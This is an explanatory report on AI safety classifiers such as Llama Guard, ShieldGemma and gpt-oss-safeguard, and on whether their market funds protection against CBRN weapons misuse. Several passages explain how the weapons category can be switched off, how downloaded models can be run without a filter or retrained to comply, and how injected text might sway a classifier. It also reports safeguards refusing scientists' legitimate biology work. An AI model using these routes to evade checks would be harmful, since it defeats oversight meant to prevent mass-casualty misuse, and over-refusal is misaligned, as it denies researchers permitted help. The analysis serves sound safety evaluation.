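# Safety classifiers and moderation models as products: whether their market pays for protection against catastrophic misuse

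## What safety classifiers do and who pays for them

A safety classifier is a model that labels a prompt or a response as allowed or not allowed under some policy. Companies that offer services built on large language models run such classifiers next to the main model, to catch requests that it should not answer and answers that it should not have given. Some classifiers are free downloads and some are metered cloud services. Others come inside a guardrail product, meaning software that wraps one or more classifiers and some fixed rules around an AI application. Burt, Maietta and Posniewski, in *AI guardrails are not enough and governance teams should understand why*, list the usual contents as keyword filters, toxicity detection and limits on what users may ask. (All three work for Luminos.AI, a vendor with an interest in selling something beyond guardrails.)

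These products mostly catch abuse, sexual material, talk of self-harm and leaked personal data. Very occasionally, a user may be trying to make a biological weapon. Whether the companies that pay for ordinary filtering also pay, in any sense, for protection against that user depends on who buys classifiers, what they lose when one fails, and how rare such attempts are.

### From AI developer to user

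An AI developer trains the general-purpose model. A deployer, which usually didn't train the model, builds a service on it, such as a bank's help desk or a tutoring app. The user types into that service and may never learn which developer's model it uses. The software trade association BSA adds an integrator between the developer and the deployer, a company that puts the model into an application for other businesses to use. Either the integrator or the deployer may install the filter, so "deployer" can cover both.

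BSA's *Effective Accountability Along the AI Value Chain* says that developers know how they made a model but generally not what other companies do with it, while deployers know how it is used, hear the complaints and often deal directly with consumers. BSA's members have a stake in how legislators divide duties between developers and deployers, but the description is hard to dispute. So the deployer normally hears about an offensive chatbot, while the developer is best placed to know whether the model could help with a pathogen. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft of voluntary guidelines, accordingly addresses most of its recommendations to developers, although it notes that applications can inherit misuse risks from the underlying model.

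A classifier can check the prompt, the response or both. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, made in partnership with NVIDIA, a chipmaker that publishes its own guardrail models, describes the uses of each position. Prompt checks are meant to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model give an answer it was trained to refuse, and prompt injection, which is text placed in a model's input to make it act against its operator's instructions. Blocking a prompt early saves the cost of running the main model. Response checks catch harmful answers to innocent-looking questions, but they may have to hold the text back until the model has finished. The article calls a guardrail "a tax on every request". Users don't ask for these checks, which add delay and computing cost even to harmless messages.

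### How a score becomes a decision

OpenAI's free moderation service for companies building on its models is a simple example of how a safety classifier works. The deployer sends in text or an image, and the classifier returns an overall flag and a score between 0 and 1 for each of thirteen categories. A higher score means more confidence that the content belongs in that category. OpenAI tells deployers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, not as an automatic decision to block. A deployer might set thresholds for a category so that it blocks everything above 0.9, sends anything between 0.6 and 0.9 to a human moderator, and lets the rest through. Lowering a threshold catches more harmful messages but also more harmless ones. OpenAI also warns that upgrades to the underlying model may shift the scores, so deployers need to recheck their thresholds over time.

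Three measures describe the result:

- Recall is the share of harmful items that the classifier flags.
- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it wrongly flags.
- Precision is the share of flags that are right.

Precision and recall belong together because, as *TRACE* (2026) points out, a classifier can reach high precision by flagging only a small subset of the unsafe content. Precision also depends on something outside the classifier, namely how common harm is in the traffic. If $r$ is recall, $f$ the false-positive rate and $p$ the share of requests that are harmful, then

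$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\,p}{r\,p + f\,(1-p)}$$

When $p$ is small, the second term dominates the denominator, and most flags are false even though $f$ looks tiny. This is the base-rate problem. Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, measured it on Tuteliq Detect, a commercial service that screens messages for fraud and bullying. On English test messages, about half of them harmful, the service had a recall of 88.6% and a false-positive rate of 1.3%, and at least 95% of its flags were right in every category. With the same two rates but harm in only 1% of messages, the formula gives a precision of about 41%. Tuzhykov's cautious estimates, which pair the lowest plausible recall with the highest plausible false-positive rate, run from 8% to 20%. An IT company commissioned the study and all its messages are synthetic, so the exact rates deserve some caution, but the drop in precision follows from the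 formula and would happen with any data.

### A worked example

In an illustrative case, a service receives 10 million requests. Of these, 100,000 are harmful in an everyday way and 10 come from users seeking help with a weapon meant to kill many people. The deployer runs one detector for each kind of harm, each with 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate.

| | Everyday detector | Catastrophic detector |
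|---|---|---|
| Requests it should flag | 100,000 | 10 |
| Correct flags | 95,000 | 9.5 |
| Missed | 5,000 | 0.5 |
| All other requests | 9,900,000 | 9,999,990 |
| False flags | 99,000 | about 100,000 |
| Precision | 49% | about 0.01% |

About half of the everyday detector's flags are correct, compared with roughly one in 10,000 of the catastrophic detector's, although the two detectors are equally good by the usual measures. To match the everyday detector's precision, the catastrophic detector would need a false-positive rate of about one in a million instead of one in a hundred.

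For everyday harm, the example may be too pessimistic. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) assumes that roughly 8% of real traffic is malicious, and at that rate nine in ten of the same detector's flags would be correct. The figure of ten catastrophic requests is a guess, but attempts are certainly rare. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) cites a database of plots with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. It lists 387 chemical plots with an apparent intent to release an agent, of which 214 ended in use and 11 caused 100 or more casualties. It also lists 89 biological plots, of which 23 ended in use. One plotter can send many requests, but a deployer could handle years of traffic without encountering a plotter.

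The uniform 1% is also a simplification, because false flags concentrate on harmless traffic that resembles the harm. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) measured this in a neighbouring field, the detection of AI agents that an attacker has taken over. One detector wrongly flagged 12% of ordinary harmless runs but 39% of those chosen to be hard, and at one attack per thousand runs, only 0.4% of its flags were correct. For a weapons detector, the hard cases are harmless requests from biologists, chemists and doctors. A recipe site would therefore see far fewer than 100,000 false alarms, and a drug company would see far more than its share.

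A detector with low precision can still be useful, because a flag need not lead to a block. The U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests a tiered approach, in which cheap automated scanning comes first and people check what it finds. At five minutes a flag, reading all 100,000 flags would take more than 8,000 hours. If a second classifier screened them first, again with 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, and its errors were independent of the first's, about 1,000 false flags and 9 true ones would remain, which a small team could read. In practice the errors would overlap, because the second classifier is likely to misjudge the same virology questions as the first.

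A buyer can therefore judge the everyday detector much more easily than the catastrophic one. Within days of installing the everyday detector, the deployer can read a sample of flags, count complaints, compare two vendors on its own traffic and adjust the threshold until the protection seems worth the annoyance. The catastrophic detector's alarms are nearly all wrong, and the rare correct one may not look correct, because, as Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* observes, a legitimate scientist could ask many of the same questions. In the example, even a product that never flagged anything would classify 99.9999% of requests correctly, and most deployers would never find out what it had missed.

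### Who bears the loss

Everyday content harms are those that occur often and affect the deployer or its users, such as hate speech, sexual content, self-harm content and leaked personal data. A deployer has its own reasons to prevent them. Burt and colleagues, writing for lawyers, stress that a chatbot creates a legal liability for the organisation that runs it when it reveals one customer's confidential information to another or gives plausible but wrong medical advice. They argue that ordinary guardrails miss many such cases. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) gives the model's primary purpose as helping developers, here the companies that build applications, to protect their users and shield their applications.

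Catastrophic misuse is the deliberate use of AI to cause mass casualties, chiefly with CBRN weapons. The Institute's guidelines cover a wider class of misuse risks to public safety and national security, including cyberattacks and sexual images of children. Most victims of a chemical or biological attack would never have used the deployer's service, so they would have no contract with the deployer and no say in which filter it buys. A court might in principle make the deployer pay damages, but tracing an attack to one company's chatbot would be difficult because, as the Institute notes, such harms often come at the end of a long chain of tasks, only some of which benefit from a model. Damages on that scale would also exceed what most companies own.

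Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality, and they usually predict that buyers will spend too little on preventing it. This prediction is strongest for a deployer with a narrow application. It is weaker for the AI developer, whose model may be used in thousands of applications. After an attack, the developer would be named in the news, and its government would want to know what precautions it had taken. If anyone in the chain has a private reason to pay for this protection, it is probably the developer.

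### Three ways a market could pay for the protection

Customers could pay directly for protection against catastrophic misuse. They are doing so if a seller would lose business by removing it. The guidelines allow for such a market by recommending that developers "build or procure" automated systems to detect misuse. A vendor's main rival is a developer that decides to build its own system.

Money for protection against catastrophic misuse could also come through spillover, when revenue from one use pays for methods, tools or staff that also serve another. A classifier for harassment and a classifier for nerve agents can share a method of training on labelled examples, servers that return an answer in a fraction of a second, and engineers who tune thresholds. Knowledge of what a dangerous question about nerve agents looks like is harder to share. According to the Institute, the expertise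 needed to assess chemical and biological risks is scarce and some of the information is closely guarded. Revenue from hate-speech filters will not produce that knowledge, so spillover probably helps much more with the engineering than with deciding what to flag.

Lastly, the protection could come with something else that the customer buys. A clear example from 2026 is Claude Fable 5, a model that the AI developer Anthropic launched with almost all biology queries blocked (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). When a classifier flagged a request, the system passed it to a less capable model. Anthropic expected many false positives and frustrated users, and accepted both because misuse in biology could be catastrophic. People who subscribed to Fable 5 for programming paid for these classifiers without asking for them.

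Some customers would have paid to have safety classifiers removed. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the model's score on a test of graduate-level science questions fell from 93.18% to 55.56% when safeguard refusals were counted as failures. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* quotes a bioengineer who described his daily experience with frontier AI in May 2026, before the August update to Fable 5, as frustrating. LatchBio argues that such refusals disrupt legitimate work and erode trust in the tools. Customers can also be billed for false positives, because Anthropic charges for certain requests that its biology classifier stops before any output. Anthropic says the charge disrupts coordinated attacks on the safeguards, and adds that biology is among the categories where its false-positive rates are lowest.

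In August 2026 Anthropic retrained the classifier, which cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its own tests, while still diverting requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design. Customers' payments kept the safeguard running, but Anthropic decided how strict it should be, and protection provided as a by-product lasts only as long as the seller or a law requires it.

These distinctions raise three questions about any product. The first is what it detects. A broad label is little evidence that a product detects catastrophic misuse. For example, OpenAI's thirteen categories include one for illicit advice that involves violence or procuring a weapon, but none specifically for CBRN weapons. The second question is who pays for the product, and for what. Even a free classifier has a funder, and a paying customer may be buying something quite different from the feature that matters for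 mass casualties. The third is how well the product works on catastrophic misuse. Answering it requires measuring recall on dangerous requests, including disguised ones, and the false-positive rate on working scientists' harmless questions, where a weapons detector is most likely to make mistakes.

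## Llama Guard and ShieldGemma: free classifiers with fixed harm categories

Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma are free safety classifiers. Both companies publish the models' weights, or parameters, so anyone can download, run and change the models. Each classifier is trained to recognise a fixed list of harm categories, called a harm taxonomy. Only Meta's taxonomy has a category for CBRN weapons.

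### Llama Guard's first three versions

Meta built the first Llama Guard, released in December 2023, on the smallest Llama 2 model, which has 7 billion parameters (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, *Llama Guard*, 2023). It had six harm categories: violence and hate, sexual content, guns and illegal weapons, controlled substances, suicide and self-harm, and criminal planning. The weapons category gave explosives, biological agents and chemical weapons as examples, so the classifier nominally covered weapons of mass destruction from the start.

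Llama Guard's training data had little on catastrophic misuse. Meta took opening prompts from a public Anthropic dataset, generated responses with an internal Llama model, and had its in-house red team (staff who attack systems to find their faults) label the results. Of 13,997 prompts, 3,915 were about criminal planning and only 166 were about guns and illegal weapons, a category that covers both pistols and pathogens.

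Inan and colleagues published results for each category, measured by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which summarises how precise a classifier stays as the threshold drops and recall rises. A perfect classifier scores 1, and random scoring gets roughly the share of harmful items in the test. On guns and illegal weapons, Llama Guard scored 0.798 for prompts and 0.716 for responses, the lowest response score of the six categories. About a quarter of the data went into the test set, so these two scores are based on roughly 40 prompts and 55 responses.

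OpenAI's moderation service, which then had no weapons category, scored 0.035 and 0.060 on the same weapons material, not much better than random. It scored 0.666 and 0.725 on violence and hate. This is some evidence that a classifier that catches one kind of harm won't catch another unless someone trains it to.

Llama Guard 2 moved to an 8-billion-parameter model from the Llama 3 family, according to OpenRouter's *LlamaGuard 2 8B*. Meta built version 3 on Llama 3.1, added support for eight languages and adopted a list of 13 hazards from MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024) describes a fourteenth category that Meta added for attempts to abuse a code interpreter, the tool a model uses to run programs.

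Meta published version 4 on April 29, 2025, the date in NVIDIA's *Llama-Guard-4-12B Overview*. Its documentation still calls this version its latest safeguard model.

### How Llama Guard 4 labels a message

Llama Guard 4 has 12 billion parameters and accepts text together with one or more images. Meta made it from Llama 4 Scout, a larger model that sends each piece of text through a shared block of parameters and some of sixteen specialised blocks. According to Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B*, the company removed the specialised blocks, kept the shared block in each layer, and trained the remaining model on labelled safety data. The resulting model fits on a single graphics processor.

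The classifier is still a language model, so a deployer uses it by sending it a prompt. The template in Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* has four parts:

1. An instruction to look for unsafe content in either the user's messages or the AI's.
2. The list of unsafe categories, with or without a description of each.
3. The conversation. To check a user's request, the deployer leaves out the AI's response. To check a response, it includes both, because the request gives context.
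4. An instruction to judge only the last message and to answer in a fixed format.

Llama Guard 4 then writes "safe", or it writes "unsafe" and, on a second line, the codes of the categories that the message violates.

A deployer that wants a score instead of a verdict can read it from the model's first token, a token being a word or part of a word. Before a language model writes anything, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Meta's *Llama-Guard-3-8B* uses the probability of "unsafe" as the score, and version 4 keeps the same output format:

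$$s = P(\text{first token} = \text{"unsafe"} \mid \text{categories, conversation})$$

The deployer then sets a threshold, as with OpenAI's moderation scores. To score a single category, the deployer lists only that category in the prompt and runs the classifier again.

Deployers can drop a category by deleting it from the list. Inan and colleagues trained the first version to handle this by changing the training examples in two ways. In some, they removed categories that the message didn't violate and kept the label. In others, they removed every category that the message did violate and changed the label to "safe". The model learned to judge a message only by the categories listed. A publisher of crime fiction can switch off the violent crimes category this way, and any deployer can switch off the weapons of mass destruction category the same way.

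Rewriting the category descriptions also works, though the gains in Meta's tests were modest. On a set of messages that OpenAI had labelled under its own policy, the first Llama Guard scored 0.837 with Meta's categories, 0.847 with OpenAI's categories in the prompt, and 0.872 with a few examples of each category added. A deployer could describe dangerous virology in its own words, but the model was trained mostly on Meta's categories. Policy-conditioned classifiers such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard normally take a written policy as input.

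### The fourteen categories

| Code | Category | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | Violent crimes | Terrorism, murder, kidnapping, cruelty to animals |
| S2 | Non-violent crimes | Fraud, theft, drug crimes, unlicensed firearms, hacking |
| S3 | Sex-related crimes | Trafficking, assault, harassment, prostitution |
| S4 | Child sexual exploitation | Any content that depicts or encourages it |
| S5 | Defamation | False and damaging claims about living people |
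| S6 | Specialized advice | Financial, medical or legal advice; claims that dangerous things are safe |
| S7 | Privacy | Sensitive personal information that isn't public |
| S8 | Intellectual property | Possible violations of someone else's rights |
| S9 | Indiscriminate weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and high-yield explosive weapons |
| S10 | Hate | Dehumanising people for traits such as race or religion |
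| S11 | Suicide and self-harm | Also self-injury and disordered eating |
| S12 | Sexual content | Erotica |
| S13 | Elections | False information about how, when or where to vote |
| S14 | Code interpreter abuse | Attacks on the system that runs a model's code |

The first thirteen categories come from MLCommons. Meta said it adopted them because every company had been testing its classifier against its own policy, which made comparisons close to meaningless. It hoped the shared list would become an industry standard, and researchers have adopted it to some extent. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how language models refuse, sorts its results by Llama Guard 3's fourteen categories. Across all the models in the study, the rate of refusals and other non-compliance ranged from 47% for specialized advice to about 95% for violent crimes.

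Most of the list covers everyday content harms, and four categories (defamation, specialized advice, privacy and intellectual property) mainly cover things a deployer could be sued over. This fits the original taxonomy, which Inan and colleagues said was meant to cover legal and policy risks shared by many companies building applications. Terrorism appears as one example under S1, but S9 is the only category devoted to weapons that could kill many people at once.

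Llama Guard's S9 category covers responses that "enable, encourage, or endorse the creation of indiscriminate weapons", with nerve gas, anthrax, cobalt bombs, fission bombs and cluster munitions among the examples. In practice the category is broader than its name suggests. When Meta's own demonstration asks Llama Guard 4 how to make a bomb, the classifier returns S9. A deployer should therefore expect its S9 flags to mix teenagers' questions about homemade explosives with questions about nerve agents.

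The category is also vague about biology. A request for help with an anthrax weapon clearly falls under S9, but Meta's description gives no rule for questions about growing or altering a pathogen when no weapon is mentioned.

### Meta's accuracy figures

Meta reports Llama Guard 4's recall, false-positive rate and F1 score for checking responses, measured on Meta's in-house test set. F1 is an average of precision and recall that drops sharply when either is low.

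| Test | Recall | False-positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English text | 69% | 11% | 61% |
| Seven other languages | 43% | 3% | 51% |
| One image | 41% | 9% | 38% |
| Several images | 61% | 9% | 52% |

Llama Guard 4 missed almost a third of the harmful English responses and more than half of those in other languages. If 1% of English responses were harmful, about 6% of its flags would be correct.

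Meta had published much better numbers for version 3, with 93% recall and a 4% false-positive rate on English responses, but those came from an older test. On the newer test, version 3 had only about 65% recall and a false-positive rate of about 14%, so version 4 isn't a step backwards. Version 3's F1 fell from 94% on the older test to about 53% on the newer one. The newer figures weight every category equally, which may account for part of the gap if some categories are much harder than others. A deployer that relied on the older model card would have expected version 3 to miss 7% of harmful responses, but it missed about 35% on Meta's newer test.

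Neither figure measures how well the classifier detects weapons requests. Meta averages version 4's results over S1 to S13, so recall on S9 could be well above or well below 69%. Evidence on biological threats has to come from outside testers. Meta also warns that adversarial or prompt injection attacks may bypass the classifier, and someone seeking a weapon has more reason than most users to try them.

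Meta separately tested one kind of serious misuse, help with cyberattacks. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* measured how often two Llama 3 models complied with such requests, with and without Llama Guard 3 checking both prompts and responses. The classifier cut the rate of harmful compliance by 50.4% for the larger model and 53.9% for the smaller one. The false refusal rate on borderline but acceptable requests was 2% when Llama Guard checked only responses and 10% when it also checked prompts. Halving the number of harmful answers may be worth the extra refusals to a company worried about its reputation, but it is much less reassuring where a single success could be disastrous and the attacker can ask again.

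### ShieldGemma and its "dangerous content"

Google released ShieldGemma in 2024 in three sizes, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, built on its open-weights Gemma 2 models. In *ShieldGemma*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024) define six types of harm: sexually explicit information, hate speech, dangerous content, harassment, violence, and obscenity and profanity. They trained the models on all six but report results only for the first four, the same four that Google offers deployers in its documentation.

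ShieldGemma's closest category to catastrophic misuse is dangerous content, defined as content that harms oneself or others. The definition's examples are "accessing or building firearms and explosive devices, promotion of terrorism, instructions for suicide", with no mention of CBRN weapons. Since these are only examples, ShieldGemma might well flag a blunt request for nerve gas as harmful to others, but a deployer has no reason to expect that from the definition. The category also has a single score, which covers both suicide instructions and car bombs.

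ShieldGemma judges one policy at a time. The deployer sends a message with a description of, say, the hate speech policy and asks whether the message violates it, and the model's answer starts with "Yes" or "No". Google turns the two likelihoods into a score:

$$s = \frac{e^{LL(\text{Yes})/T} + \alpha}{e^{LL(\text{Yes})/T} + e^{LL(\text{No})/T} + 2\alpha}$$

$LL$ is the log-likelihood that the model assigns to each word. Raising $T$ makes the scores less extreme, and raising $\alpha$ pulls them towards one half. The published results use $T=1$ and $\alpha=0$, which reduces the score to the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". Checking a message against all four policies requires asking the model four questions, one for each policy.

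What sets ShieldGemma apart from the first Llama Guard is mainly its training data, most of which other language models wrote. Real conversations contain few harmful examples and raise privacy problems. Zeng and colleagues proceeded as follows:

1. They restricted the task to English and to four harms (hate, dangerous content, sexual content and harassment). Google's Gemini model then listed topics and subtopics for each harm, along with uses such as emails and tweets.
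2. A language model wrote prompts for combinations of these. One combination of "chef", "stereotype" and "report" produced a request for a report on how hot-headed and bossy head chefs are. This step gave 50,000 user messages and 50,000 pairs of a prompt and a response.
3. A second model criticised batches of examples for lack of variety or difficulty, and a third wrote new ones in reply, which added 20,000. The team also took 14,000 examples from a public Anthropic dataset.
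4. To save on labelling, they selected 15,000 examples. An algorithm grouped similar texts, favoured those on which an earlier Gemma model was least certain, and drew from each group in turn. It also kept a tenth of the confident cases, in case the model was confidently wrong.
5. Three people labelled each example, and the majority decided.
6. A language model swapped identity terms, for example one nationality for another, to make more training examples, and people removed the bad ones.
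7. The team trained Gemma 2 on 10,500 of the selected examples, plus those with swapped terms, and kept 4,500 for testing.

Google could use the same pipeline for chemical or biological weapons, since little in it is specific to hate speech except the instructions in the first step. The labelling in the fifth step would be the hard part, because three raters can recognise an ethnic slur by majority vote but would need scientific training to tell a dangerous laboratory protocol from a harmless one. A language model that wrote realistic examples would also produce the information that the classifier should block.

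Google's headline result in 2024 was that ShieldGemma beat Llama Guard by 10.8% on public benchmarks. That figure is the gap in average AUPRC, in percentage points, between the 9-billion-parameter ShieldGemma and the first Llama Guard, which already had two successors by the end of July that year. The scores were 0.907 and 0.847 on OpenAI's moderation set, and 0.782 and 0.626 on ToxicChat, a set of real conversations with chatbots. OpenAI's set covers sexual content, hate, violence, harassment and self-harm, and ToxicChat's labels mark toxic language, so one classifier could outperform another on both without recognising any questions about weapons.

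### ShieldGemma 2, for images only

Google announced ShieldGemma 2, a 4-billion-parameter model, alongside Gemma 3 on March 12, 2025. *Safer and Multimodal* (Kurniawan, Zeng and Mullins, 2025) presents it as a way to check the safety of both real and computer-generated images. In January 2026, Google's *ShieldGemma* page still offered the 2024 models for text and ShieldGemma 2 for images.

The image model comes with three policies: sexually explicit content, violence and gore, and dangerous content, whose examples are again firearms, explosives, terrorism and suicide. Deployers can write their own policy, but *ShieldGemma 2* (2025) cautions that Google trained the model only on these three. Google's researchers generated about 10,000 images per policy, added 120,000 real ones from the web, and used Gemini to label them. They also generated images from descriptions that the first ShieldGemma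 had misjudged, to train the new model on borderline cases.

On Google's internal test of about 500 images for dangerous content, 67% of them harmful, ShieldGemma 2 reached 95.6% precision and 91.9% recall. These figures imply a false-positive rate of about 9%. At that rate, if 1% of a service's images were dangerous, only about one flag in ten would be correct. According to the ShieldGemma 2 paper, the model can't handle images that are harmful only because of the text written on them. This is a serious gap for weapons, because a photographed page of instructions differs from a harmless page only in its text.

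### Why the companies give them away

Inan and colleagues wanted people to be able to use and adapt Llama Guard without depending on paid services, and Meta hoped to spread a common standard. Google's documentation places ShieldGemma in a toolkit for improving the safety of AI applications "as part of the Gemma ecosystem".

Meta and Google also have a plausible commercial motive for giving away classifiers, although neither company states it. They want businesses to build on Llama and Gemma. A business that rents a model from OpenAI can call a free moderation service, while one that downloads a model has to find its own filter. A free classifier meets that need. Economists would call the classifier a complement, a product that makes another one more attractive. Meta recommended running Llama Guard 3 with Llama 3.1 and designed Llama Guard 4 for the Llama 4 models.

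Once a company has a base model, a classifier is also cheap to make. Inan and colleagues trained the first Llama Guard in 500 steps on one machine with eight processors. Other companies then distribute the classifier for their own reasons. NVIDIA, for example, hosts Llama Guard 4 on a page that also promotes its chips. Meta offered the classifier on its Llama API, a hosted service it opened in preview in April 2025, according to SecurityWeek's *Meta Releases Llama AI Open Source Protection Tools*.

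AI developers therefore fund these classifiers from their wider businesses, and deployers pay only for the computing. Protection against weapons of mass destruction is included only as one item on a general list of harms. Meta included it in 2023 and kept it when it adopted the MLCommons hazards. Google left it out of ShieldGemma's definitions and still released the model as a general safety tool, which suggests that the omission did little to deter the companies Google wanted to attract.

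Adoption figures don't show what deployers value. Hugging Face, the site where most developers get open models, showed 154,991 downloads of Llama Guard 4 in a month in mid-2026. One company's servers may download the same model many times, and a single copy may check millions of messages or sit unused on a researcher's disk. The count also leaves out businesses that use the classifier through a host such as NVIDIA, and it doesn't show how many deployers keep S9 switched on or would miss it if it were removed.

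### What the licences require

The Llama 4 licence covers Meta's main models as well as the classifier, and its conditions are fairly light for most deployers. Those who redistribute the models or build them into a product must include a copy of the licence and display the words "Built with Llama". All users must obey the law and Meta's acceptable use policy. Companies with more than 700 million monthly users need separate permission. Meta gives no warranty and makes users solely responsible for deciding whether a use is appropriate.

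The Llama licence itself does not require anyone to run Llama Guard or any other filter alongside a Llama model. Google's *ShieldGemma 2 model card* shows that users must also accept the Gemma licence before they download that model, and Google applies its prohibited-use policy to the ShieldGemma models. These terms give Meta and Google grounds to act against a company that breaks them, but they are unlikely to deter a person planning a mass killing.

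### Users who never install the filter

Llama Guard is a separate program that the deployer has to call, and the main model runs equally well without it. Someone who downloads a Llama model to make a weapon is their own deployer and can leave the classifier out, so even a perfect version of Llama Guard would not stop them. The main model may still refuse, because its developer trained it to, but a user who holds the weights can retrain it to comply.

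Defenders of optional filters can reply that most people use models through an app or website, where the company can check every message whether or not the user agrees. Running a large model privately takes expensive hardware and some skill, and many would-be attackers have neither. Small hosts also lose their best excuse for not having a classifier when a free one fits on a single processor.

This argument works well for everyday harms, where the aim is to reduce the total and a filter on 99% of traffic prevents close to 99% of what it can detect. It is weaker for catastrophic misuse, because attackers aren't a random sample of users. A determined attacker can try several services to find one that has dropped S9 or runs no classifier. If that fails, they can download a model. If the remaining 1% of traffic is unfiltered, the most dangerous users have a strong reason to move there.

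The remaining protection then depends largely on how much more capable the filtered service's model is than the models available for download. If the gap is large, the filter forces an attacker to use a weaker model, which could decide whether an attack works. If a downloadable model is already good enough for the task, the attacker only has to spend the time and money to set it up.

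## gpt-oss-safeguard and Shieldstral: classifiers that apply a written policy

A deployer can delete or reword Llama Guard's categories, but the model still works best on the harms that Meta trained it to recognise. A policy-conditioned classifier uses a written policy instead of a fixed list. The deployer writes the policy in ordinary language and sends it with each message, and the classifier checks whether the message breaks it. OpenAI released one such classifier, gpt-oss-safeguard, in October 2025, and the French AI developer Mistral released another, Shieldstral, in August 2026. In principle, either could screen for biological weapons once someone writes the policy.

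### From a policy to a verdict

gpt-oss-safeguard comes in two sizes, with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. Both are retrained versions of gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weights models, and both handle text only. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) calls the release a research preview and offers the models under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use and modify them.

According to the announcement, an ordinary classifier is trained to infer the policy from thousands of examples that people have labeled under it, so changing a rule requires new labels and new training. With gpt-oss-safeguard, the deployer gives the model the written policy and can change a rule by editing the text.

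One of OpenAI's suggested users is a video game forum that wants to find posts about cheating. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends a policy in four parts: instructions, definitions, criteria and examples. A short one for such a forum might look like this:

> **Instructions.** Decide whether the post breaks this policy. Return a label and the number of any rule the post breaks.
>
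> **Definitions.** A cheat is software, or a bug in the game, that gives a player an unfair advantage in online matches.
>
> **Violates.** CH1: offers or sells a cheat. CH2: asks for a cheat or explains how to use one.
>
> **Safe.** Reports of cheaters, complaints about cheating, and changes to single-player games.
>
> **Examples.** "Selling an aimbot, $10 a month" breaks CH1. "Is the player in this clip using an aimbot?" is safe.

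Suppose someone posts: "My brother got banned for a wallhack. Which ones does the new anti-cheat still miss?" The check would then run as follows:

1. The forum's software sends the policy as the model's standing instructions and the post as the user's message.
2. The model writes out its reasoning. It might note that the first sentence only reports a ban, which is safe, while the second asks for cheats that still work, which falls under CH2.
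3. In a separate part of its output, the model returns the verdict in the format that the policy asked for, here "violation, CH2".
4. The forum's software decides what to do with the verdict. It could hide the post, warn the user or pass the case to a moderator.

A keyword filter would have trouble here, because the policy's harmless example and the advertisement both contain the word "aimbot". If the forum later decides to allow discussion of which cheats evade detection, it rewrites CH2 and the new rule applies to the next post.

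A real policy would be longer. The guide suggests 400 to 600 tokens, with four to six borderline examples, and advises against words such as "usually". The deployer can set the reasoning effort to low, medium or high; higher settings are slower but more thorough.

### What 46.3% accuracy means

OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) compares the two models with gpt-oss, with OpenAI's larger general model gpt-5-thinking, and with its internal classifier, Safety Reasoner. The first column of results comes from an internal test, and the other two are F1 scores on public datasets.

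| Model | Multi-policy accuracy | OpenAI's 2022 moderation set | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

The 46.3% accuracy on OpenAI's internal test understates how often the model applies any one policy correctly. OpenAI gives the model several policies at once and counts an answer as correct only if the labels for all of them are right. If there were five policies and the errors were independent, a score of 46.3% would correspond to about 86% accuracy on each policy. With ten policies, it would be about 93%.

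OpenAI doesn't report how many policies it used, which harms they covered or how many messages it tested, so the lead of about three points over gpt-5-thinking could be partly chance. The gain of almost 14 points over gpt-oss-120b is more convincing because it appears at both model sizes, and it suggests that training on policy labelling helps a lot.

The differences are small on the two public datasets, which Google also used for ShieldGemma, and neither dataset shows how the models would apply a policy on pathogens.

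OpenAI also gives two limitations. Classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and OpenAI says a dedicated classifier may be the better choice for more complex risks. The reasoning also takes time and computing power, so a large platform would struggle to run it on everything. Both limitations matter for preventing weapons misuse, because disguised requests about pathogens are surely among the more complex risks, and a deployer would have to check nearly all its traffic to find the very few dangerous messages.

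Another weakness appears in OpenAI's tests of the models as chatbots, a use it doesn't recommend. In one, a user's message tries to make the model say "access granted" although its standing instructions forbid it. The 120-billion-parameter safeguard model passed 73% of the time and the smaller one 51%, both worse than the gpt-oss models they came from. OpenAI considers this less important for a tool that end users don't talk to. But strangers often write the text a classifier checks, and they can add a sentence addressed to the classifier. The test didn't involve classification, so it is only weak evidence that this would work.

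### Safety Reasoner and its use in biology

OpenAI first developed this method for its own use, in an internal tool called Safety Reasoner. It trained the tool on policy labelling tasks, rewarding it when its judgments matched those of human experts. With Safety Reasoner, OpenAI can change a safety policy faster than it could retrain a classifier. When OpenAI launches a model, it often starts with strict policies and extensive checking, then adjusts the policies as it learns what users do.

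OpenAI says safety reasoning took as much as 16% of total computing in some launches, a figure it presents as the top of a range, not as typical. At 16%, a deployer would spend about 19 cents on safety reasoning for every dollar spent on other computing, and few would volunteer to pay that much.

OpenAI names biology among the tool's uses. In "domains such as biology and self-harm", small, fast classifiers with high recall first pick out messages that touch on the subject. Safety Reasoner then reviews those messages and sorts the main model's outputs by a detailed taxonomy that determines how to respond. OpenAI says this forms part of the safeguards on GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent. Safety Reasoner also checks images and videos, including those from the video generator Sora 2, for ordinary policy violations.

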